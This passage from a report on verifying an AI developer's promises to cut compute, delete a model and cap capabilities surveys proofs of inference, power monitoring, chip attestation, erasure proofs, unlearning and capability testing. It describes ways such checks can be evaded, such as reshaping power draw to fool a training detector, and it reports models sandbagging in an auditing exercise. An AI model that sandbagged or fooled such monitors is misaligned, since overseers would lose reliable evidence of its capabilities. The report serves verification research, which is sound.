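The developer could keep that machine in a shielded room with hardly any way for data to leave. Cankaya estimates that this isolation could limit secret leaks to a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. A one-megabyte description of a new training method would take a little over two hours, so isolation protects model weights much better than it protects ideas.

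If the developer trusts the machine and the verifier doesn't, the secrets are safer, but the verifier learns less. The verifier can use the hashes to confirm that the recorded output follows from the recorded input, but it can't see the program. A training job passes this test just as a customer's question does, because training also turns an input into an output and can be rerun.

In 2026, Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed a way for a verifier to rule out training without reading the developer's program. The developer commits in advance to a frozen copy of the model and its inference code. Every recorded output must then be reproducible by running that copy on a small amount of recorded input with a small amount of computing. The verifier caps the input size, output size and computing for each input-output pair, and training won't fit within those limits.

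The argument relies on training needing far more data and computing than a conversation. A conversation of a million tokens is about 2 megabytes of input. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much data and at least a million times as much computing. The developer could try to cut the run into conversation-sized pieces, but each piece would have to start from the state in which the last one ended. For a very large model, that state takes up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the allowed input.

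A cheater could compress the state, or train only a small add-on to the model, but the reduction in size would have to be very large. The frozen copy is a more obvious weak point. If the developer can replace it at any time, it can put a partly trained model into each new copy. The verifier would need to restrict replacements and know that the frozen model was a permitted one, which is difficult to check on a machine that only the developer trusts. Reuter and colleagues' proposal so far rests on an argument about sizes, and no test against a determined cheater appears to have been published.

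### What FlashProve can prove

With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier wouldn't need a machine that runs the developer's model. The developer would prove mathematically that a model it had committed to gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Such proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, takes about a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. Checking the result by multiplying both sides of the equation by the same random column of numbers takes about 300 million multiplications and almost certainly exposes any error.

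On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype its staff built with researchers at several universities and companies. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could "contribute to a toolkit" for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI.

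The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 then proves about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 18.8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one.

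Making proofs with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, a widely used inference program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The comparison uses vLLM's time to read text, which is faster per token than writing it, so the multiple would be lower for long answers. FlashProve is still a big advance over an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for VerInf to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve needs about 9 seconds for the same number when it works on a batch of requests.

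Proving every answer at 94 times the normal cost would be too expensive for any developer, but a verifier needs proofs for only a random sample. If it demands a proof for one answer in 10,000, proving adds less than 1% to the computing bill. An answer of 1,024 tokens holds about 2 kilobytes, so a developer trying to smuggle a one-terabyte update out of the racks disguised as customers' answers would need about 500 million false answers. The verifier would ask for proofs of about 50,000 of them, which the developer couldn't supply. The developer must have committed to every answer before the verifier chooses the sample, which the network taps are meant to ensure.

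FlashProve isn't ready for that use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of text at a time, far less than many real conversations. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and it reveals the model's architecture. Anthropic warned that the time needed to make a proof could leak information about the weights. The team proved important security properties in Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs by computer, but Help Net Security reports that there is no guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

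The most serious problem for a verifier is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial systems use rounded decimals (floating-point numbers) and usually choose tokens partly at random. The researchers compared 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model, and none matched its top choice at every position (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). An honest developer that served customers in the usual way could therefore fail an exact check every time. FlashProve also has a more lenient setting, but passing it doesn't establish how the model produced the text.

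In *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) proposes proving the floating-point calculation itself. The developer serves customers as usual, records the calculation, and later proves randomly chosen pieces of it, with a small allowance for rounding. Song tested the rounding rules on millions of pieces from five models without a false rejection. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the method is far from practical for frontier models.

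Song's default settings also allow a developer to skip or fake just under half of the calculation for each answer. These settings are meant to catch a company that sells access to an expensive model but runs a cheap one. A verifier worried about training would want stricter settings, because skipping half the calculation could free chips for other uses. Lowering the share that can be skipped or faked from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work.

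Progress may remain fast. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Some groups at the meeting were also working on proofs of how much computing a training run had used.

### Valid proofs and busy chips

A proof alone can't let regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference, although Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists this among Anthropic's intended uses. Song explains that a proof shows the developer has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip did it. The developer in the example could serve every customer honestly with 150,000 H100-equivalents and retrain the deleted model on the other 150,000 in 200 days, and every proof would still be valid.

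The verifier could add up the work the proven answers required and compare it with what 300,000 H100-equivalents can do. But chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory and typically use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. If the proven work accounts for only half of that capacity, the verifier can't tell whether the rest was idle or used for training. To limit hidden training to 1% of capacity, the developer would have to account for the other 99%. It could fill the gap with pointless calculations and prove those too, but this would use more electricity and might slow the service.

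The verifier has to combine proofs with a method that covers every declared chip, such as taps or bandwidth limits on all the racks. Even then, the verifier would learn nothing about chips in an undeclared hall.

### Reading the power supply

Some methods try to recognise training from its physical effects, without seeing any of the data. During training, chips alternate steadily between calculating and exchanging updates, while during inference their workload rises and falls with customers' demand. Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training periods from the electric current, which shows that the difference is easy to detect when nobody is hiding it.

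A verifier also has to consider false alarms. If it checked 7,500 racks every hour and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of the checks, the verifier would get 180 false alarms a day. Because a training run lasts for weeks, the verifier could look for racks flagged repeatedly, but a new kind of customer work could also trigger repeated alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used signals that chips report themselves, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic over their connections. A developer that controls the chips' software can falsify these signals. Readings from a separate sensor on the power cable are harder to falsify, but the developer can change the current by changing how it trains. In a 2026 demonstration, an amateur investigator asked an AI model to write a training program whose power use traced the outline of a reclining man. The program varied the chip's power draw between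 about 100 and 250 watts by cutting the calculations into pieces of different widths. The outline was imperfect, but the training was real, and its calculations exactly matched those of a standard program.

That test used a small network on one chip, and disguising the work of thousands of chips might slow a training run a great deal. But the result means a verifier can't assume Kimpson's 99.9% would hold for a developer trying to deceive the monitor. Physical signals could help a verifier decide which racks to examine more closely, and they would make cheating more expensive.

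Network traffic may be harder to disguise than power use, because training has to move updates between racks in some form. A verifier could look for large transfers at regular intervals without reading their contents. Low-communication training makes these transfers smaller and rarer, which weakens both this test and the bandwidth limit.

### Chips that report on themselves

A modern AI chip can also produce evidence about its own work. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential computing mode, which creates a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can measure the software it has loaded and sign a report with a secret key installed at the factory. Someone far away can check the signature and compare the measurement with that of an approved program.

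noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* explains that a security chip measures each stage as a machine starts up, and another server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are right. The technology is already on sale. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a related scheme, which they called "just a sketch".

Assessments of how soon a verifier could use self-reports depend on the task. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proof that a given model produced a given answer as achievable in the near term, because the hardware exists and cloud companies could adapt it within two or three years. But it found that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for using AI models offered customers such proof, and that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't document it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks at the harder task of monitoring AI chips for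 a regulator or a treaty body and concludes that more research is needed. One reason is that the confidential mode didn't yet support jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation.

Cloud customers use the confidential mode to protect their data from the company that owns the machines, and they assume that the company won't attack its own chips in a laboratory. According to noze, Nvidia says the H100's protections don't cover "sophisticated physical attacks". In a drawdown, however, the developer may own the chips and have years to try such attacks. If it extracted one chip's key, it could sign false reports.

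A rival government would also have to trust Nvidia not to give factory keys to an American developer or to US intelligence. Song adds that a method based on Nvidia's confidential mode doesn't work on chips that Google and Amazon design. Self-reports are therefore more useful to a domestic regulator than to a rival government, because the regulator can punish false statements and order the manufacturer to cooperate.

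### How ready each method is

In the table, "demonstrated at scale" means companies use the technology in normal operations. "Prototype" means someone has built and measured a working part, and "design only" means the evidence consists of arguments and calculations.

| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle to using it in a drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limit on every rack | Design only | Low-communication training may reduce the slowdown from 10,000 times to 10 times or less |
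| Recording traffic | Prototype, at 400 gigabits a second on one link | Amodo Design's recorder lost small packets, and newer links are four times as fast |
| Reproducible arithmetic | Demonstrated at scale at some AI companies | Other developers would have to change their software |
| Rerunning sampled jobs | Prototype | The two sides must agree on whose hardware does the rerun |
| Complete recording and rerun system for rival states | Design only | Nobody has built and attacked the whole of Cankaya's design |
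| Limits on the data and computing behind each output | Design only | The verifier must know that the frozen model is a permitted one |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of whole-number inference | Prototype, on a 400-billion-parameter model | It doesn't match ordinary inference and handles only 1,024 tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of floating-point inference | Prototype, mostly on small models | Song's default settings tolerate too much missing work |
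| Recognising training from power use | Prototype | A developer can reshape its power use |
| Chips that report on themselves | Demonstrated at scale for protecting cloud customers, design only for checking the chips' owner | The owner can attack the chips, and a rival must trust the manufacturer |

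## Whether deleted models and reduced capabilities can be confirmed

The developer in the example also promised to delete its newest model and to run nothing above a named capability level. These two promises give an inspector much less to count than the 200,000 chips do.

### Proving that a machine is empty

A verifier can confirm that a computer's old data is gone without searching for the deleted file. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed a method for small devices such as wireless sensors. The verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, then asks for the data back. Nobody can compress truly random data, so the device must store all of it to return it, which overwrites whatever was there before.

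Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint depends on a key, which is the last piece of random data to arrive. The device can't start the calculation until it has the key, so it has to store all the data that came before. With an ordinary hash, the device could compute the fingerprint as the data arrived, without storing it.

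They tried this on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Receiving the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the fingerprint took another 28 seconds with the fastest of three methods. A verifier can save time by checking only a sample. If the memory has 5,120 blocks and the device has kept old data in 51 of them, checking 512 random blocks exposes it with a probability of about 1 − 0.99^512, or 99.4%. (The paper gives 99.94%, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.)

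The proof holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and no other computer helps during the test. Those assumptions are reasonable for a cheap sensor that may be infected with a virus, but they are harder to justify for an AI developer, which owns its racks, has years to alter them, and keeps thousands of other computers in the same building.

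Amodo Design has adapted the method to AI hardware. It estimates that erasing a GB200 system with its disks would take 24 hours, and that erasing a compute tray without disks would take 43 minutes. The firm extrapolated these times from smaller tests rather than from erasing a rack. It erased a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, overwriting more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia's H200 chips could generate the filler data, and timed how long it took to fill a single one-terabyte drive.

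A full rack holds about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send over one fast link. Amodo Design therefore has the machine generate the filler itself from a short seed. The machine could then discard the filler and regenerate whatever the verifier asks for. To prevent this, Amodo Design makes each number depend on a long chain of earlier ones, and the verifier sets a time limit for answers. Amodo Design allowed one millisecond, in which its processor could carry out about 40,900 steps. Regenerating a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps, so a machine that answers in time must have had the number in memory.

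A few thousand such requests are enough. If the developer secretly keeps a one-terabyte model in a rack with 500 terabytes of memory, it is missing 0.2% of the filler, and 1,500 random requests have a 95% chance of asking for some of the missing filler. But the verifier has to simultaneously fill all the memory that could hold the model, or the developer could move the model to a disk that the verifier has already checked. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design hasn't yet worked out how to erase it.

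Disks are the slowest part. The test drive began at its advertised speed of about 4,000 megabytes a second but slowed to between 70 and 180 after about 12 gigabytes. Filling it took an hour and 35 minutes, and the 24-hour figure comes from applying that rate to 15 terabytes. Filling several drives at once might be much faster.

Disks also contain spare storage that a computer can't normally reach. Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gigabyte unerased by running a stripped-down operating system, but a developer that reprogrammed its drives could also use the spare storage. By one outside reading of the firm's figures, a full rack has about 110 terabytes of it, enough for 110 copies of a one-terabyte model. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping disks out of the racks, or by crushing the old ones in front of inspectors, since disks cost far less than AI chips.

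### Copies somewhere else

Suppose the developer served its newest model from 2,500 racks, and the verifier proves that all of them have been erased. An engineer who copied the weights to a portable drive the week before would still have the model. Erasing more machines wouldn't help, because the proof covers only the machines tested, at the time of the test.

A material balance doesn't help much either, because a developer can make more copies of a file without creating any purchase records.

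Encrypting a model, which is sometimes presented as an alternative to deleting it, lets whoever holds the key restore it, and a key is short enough to write on a slip of paper. OpenAI, for example, said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Encryption would be more useful if every stored copy had always depended on a key kept inside one tamper-resistant device. Destroying that device in front of witnesses would then make all the stored copies useless. The verifier would still need to know that nobody had ever saved an unencrypted copy, and chips need unencrypted weights to run the model.

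To reduce the doubt about copies, the verifier has to start tracking them before the deletion, and preferably before training ends. A custody log would list each copy, the machine that holds it, the person who authorised it and the date of its erasure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests two measures that would make such a log harder to falsify. Developers would give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every model version they save during training. Monitors would record who enters and leaves a data centre and which devices each person handles inside.

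The commitments would let an inspector who found a stray file confirm that it was the deleted model, but only if the file was an exact copy. If someone had changed a single weight, the file would no longer match the commitment, even though the model would behave just as before.

Limiting a data centre's outgoing data slows down copying a model out over the network. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep a model's weights inside one data centre with strong security and to watch that site closely. If the site could send out only one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take between 11 and 12 days to leave, or about 17 hours if the developer could compress the weights 16-fold. The limit gives the verifier time to notice a long transfer, but it can't recover a copy that left before the limit was in place. It also has to be combined with searches at the door, because someone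 could carry a copy out on a storage device.

Insiders may know about copies that neither the custody log nor the network records show. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and say governments could set them up with relatively little preparation. Interviewers could question engineers separately about who had access to the backups and compare their answers with the log. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to work well, but Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

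That caveat matters more for a copied model than for hidden chips, because one person can copy a file, while a secret data centre needs builders, electricians and operators. Using the copy later would require more people to know about it, so a witness is more likely to come forward then than when the copy is made.

The agreement also has to define what counts as the model. Before deleting it, the developer could train a second model on its answers, a common technique called distillation. The second model would have different weights but may have many of the same skills. Unless the promise covers models derived from the deleted one, the developer could keep it while losing very little capability.

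A verifier may learn more from monitoring the chips that could run a surviving copy than from searching for the copy. A model stored on a drive can't do anything until someone loads it onto suitable hardware. If the 300,000 H100-equivalents still in use can run only approved models, the developer would have to run the copy somewhere else. But a one-terabyte model may fit in a single rack, which a search for large undeclared data centres would be unlikely to find.

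### Removing a skill from a model

A developer might prefer to keep its newest model and remove only its dangerous knowledge or skills, a process called unlearning. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model from scratch without the unwanted data. This is expensive, so many researchers work on approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the existing weights until the model resembles one that never saw the data.

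Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that nobody can confirm either kind by looking at the finished weights. They considered a developer that claims to have removed some data but hasn't changed its model. Each training step adjusts the weights by an average over a small batch of examples. Different batches can have nearly the same average, just as 1 and 5 have the same average as 2 and 4, so the same weights can come from training with or without the disputed data.

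They compare this to a Lego castle made of bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell by looking at the castle whose brick is in the wall.

A training log is limited evidence of which data a model was trained on. If a verifier reruns a recorded step and gets the recorded result, the log is plausible, but a different batch of data might have given the same result. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can make that an auditor could check is that it ran a particular unlearning procedure. They suggest proving this cryptographically.

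In 2024, Binchi Zhang and colleagues reached a similarly discouraging result in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. The main checks open to people who have asked a company to remove their data either test how the model behaves on specially marked data or repeat parts of the unlearning process. Zhang's team showed that a dishonest company could pass both kinds while keeping what it had promised to remove.

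Both papers are mainly about privacy, where the question is whose data went into a model. The verifier of a drawdown usually cares about what the model can do and can test that directly. The argument by Thudi and colleagues applies in full when the promise concerns the data, for example if the developer says it retrained its model without any papers on dangerous viruses. The verifier then has to secure the training data before the run begins, and either check the retraining while it happens or recompute parts of it.

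### How quickly removed skills return

A model can stop showing a skill without losing it. Research has found that a small amount of further training rarely changes what a model can do. It tends to hide the skill instead, and a little more training can bring it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently defeat existing techniques for keeping such skills from returning. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, and a large training run has many thousands.

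O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents related to biological threats from the data for some of the models. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect ones, and in one version a small AI model then reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

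O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology, which served as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did badly on these questions, but filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models given conventional safeguards after training.

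This is encouraging, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on. A developer with the weights, a large library and 300,000 H100-equivalents could train on far more. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, which may learn a missing subject from fewer examples.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use the relevant information when it was put in the prompt, as a search tool would do. Another safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

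Filtering would be an awkward way to keep the promise in the example. The developer would have to train a new model, which could occupy all of its remaining chips for about 100 days, and still delete the old one. Filtering also seems better suited to removing facts than general abilities. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data, but hacking draws on ordinary programming, which no developer would want to remove.

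Further training is a more useful test. In the 2024 paper *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took facts that a model could no longer recall after unlearning, trained it on some of them, and asked it about others that nobody could have guessed from the first group. With the unlearning methods they tested, this restored 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from the model's main training. The new training hadn't supplied the answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

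A verifier could test a developer's claim to have removed a skill from a model by training a copy of the model on one set of problems and testing it on a very different set. If the training restores performance on the second set, the developer probably only hid the skill. The verifier would need permission to train the copy, presumably on a machine that both sides had accepted, and the copy would also need to be erased afterwards.

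### What a low score means

The capability promise in the example sets a maximum score on a fixed set of hacking tasks. The score depends on how hard the tester works to get the model to perform well, an effort researchers call elicitation. A tester can improve the instructions, provide software tools, allow more time to reason, or train the model on a few examples.

Whether a developer has kept its promise can depend only on how many tries the model gets at each task. Suppose the promised limit is 30% of tasks solved, and the model solves 20% with one try each. If every task had a 20% chance of success on every try, the model would solve 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, within ten tries. The real increase would be smaller, because a model usually solves some tasks every time and others never, but it could easily break the limit.

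A model that scores zero may still have some of the capability being tested. If it fails all 100 tasks in a random sample, its true success rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. A 3% success rate may be enough for someone willing to make thousands of attempts at a task such as breaking into a power grid.

A developer under a capability limit wants its model to score low, so it has little reason to try hard to elicit the model's full capabilities. Its own elicitation is fairly trustworthy when it is selling the model, because it then wants the highest score it can get. Under a limit, the verifier should do the elicitation itself and report how much effort it made.

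Scher and Thiergart describe three requirements for a test that two governments could both accept. It has to use the right model, protect each side's secrets, and measure what matters. Comparing the weights with an earlier commitment would confirm the model's identity. To keep the test and the weights private, they suggest using the confidential mode on Nvidia's chips, though it may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Measurement may be the hardest part. They think the science of evaluation is still at such an early stage that some important properties could remain impossible to verify even if engineers solved the security problems.

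A model might also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, because its developer trained it to or because it learned to on its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, organised to find out whether auditors would notice. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models from their answers, internal activity and response to further training.

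The auditors couldn't reliably tell the models that were holding back from the honest ones. The models' answers alone weren't enough, because a strong model that holds back can look like a weak model doing its best. Methods that examined internal activity were more promising but also unreliable. Further training was the best way to recover hidden ability, and training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in the models that were holding back. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

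This result is a bigger problem for proving deception than for checking a capability limit. To accuse a developer of deception, an auditor has to know why the score rose, but a verifier checking the limit needs only the highest score that reasonable effort can produce. If one demonstration takes the model over the limit, the model is over the limit whatever the reason, because the developer could give it the same demonstration.

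The promise would then have to specify how much further training counts as reasonable, because a model can learn a skill it never had if it is trained for long enough. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest a rough scale. Several hundred training steps restored knowledge that a developer had only suppressed, while models that were never trained on the material resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps. A test of 1,000 steps might have separated the two groups. That figure comes from small models and one subject, so a verifier would need to calibrate it on larger models whose training history it already knew.

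These tests also cover only the models the developer presents. To look for a stronger model used internally, the verifier would have to rely on insiders and on evidence about chips.

### More capability from fewer chips

The developer could cut its computing power exactly as promised and still end the year with more capable models, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI and its collaborators estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is almost a threefold improvement each year.

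Suppose the developer goes from 500,000 H100-equivalents to 300,000, a cut of 40%, and its training methods become three times as efficient over the next year. Its remaining chips can then do as much as

300,000 × 3 = 900,000 H100-equivalents

could have done with the old methods. That is 1.8 times what it had before the cut. The efficiency gain needed to cancel the cut is 500,000 ÷ 300,000, or 1.67 times, which the developer reaches in

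ln(1.67) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.47 years

or a little under six months. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of the estimated range.

| Gain in efficiency over a year | What 300,000 H100-equivalents can do after a year, measured by the old methods | Time until the gain cancels the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 540,000 | 10 months |
| 3 times | 900,000 | 5.6 months |
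| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 1,580,000 | 3.7 months |

Even at the slow end, the developer is ahead of its starting point within a year. With the threefold gain, it could also retrain the deleted model in about 33 days instead of 100.

The cut still leaves the developer 40% below the equivalent of 1.5 million chips it would otherwise have had. If efficiency improves at the same pace either way, the cut delays each new level of capability by about five and a half months. The delay could be longer because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments to test new methods, or shorter if better AI models speed up the research.

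To keep its effective training power at 300,000, the developer would have to cut its chips to 100,000 after one year and about 33,000 after two. No company is likely to agree to that in advance. A verifier could instead ask the developer to show each year how much compute its current code needs to match an older reference model, and then adjust the limit. But the developer would have a reason to withhold its most efficient code from the test, so the result would be only a minimum estimate of the efficiency gain.

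Capability can also rise without any training. Many models do better when they reason for longer or make several attempts and choose the best. With the same chips and weights, a developer that answered a tenth as many questions could use ten times as much computing on each, including its hardest problems. A capability limit should therefore state how much computing is allowed for each task, and an auditor could check the developer's internal use against that figure.

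Better tools can also make a reduced model more capable. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked certain knowledge but could use it when someone supplied it, so connecting such a model to a search engine could restore much of what the filtering had removed. A model that passed its test in January might exceed the limit in June because an engineer had given it better software. The verifier would need to repeat the test regularly, using the best tools then available and new tasks that the developer hasn't seen.

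### What a verifier could certify

Some statements about the developer's models would be well supported, provided that they were narrow and dated.

| Statement | Evidence for it | What could change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| This version of the model answered customers' requests during March | A commitment to the weights, and proofs or reruns of a random sample of answers | The developer could switch to another version in April |
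| This rack held no model at noon on 1 March | Random filler in all its memory at once, timed answers, and an inspection for altered hardware or hidden disks | Anyone with a copy could load it again that afternoon |
| Testers didn't find this skill after a stated number of attempts, hours of work and training steps, with named tools | The test records, and a check that the tested weights match those in use | More effort or better tools could reveal the skill |

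The verifier couldn't certify that the newest model no longer existed. It could report that every listed copy was gone, that the exit controls had recorded no large transfer since a certain date, and that the staff it interviewed knew of no other copies. An honest developer would also want that report, to avoid ending up in Iraq's position. A rival government would have to decide whether the remaining chance of a hidden copy was small enough, given that the developer could probably train a similar model within a few months.
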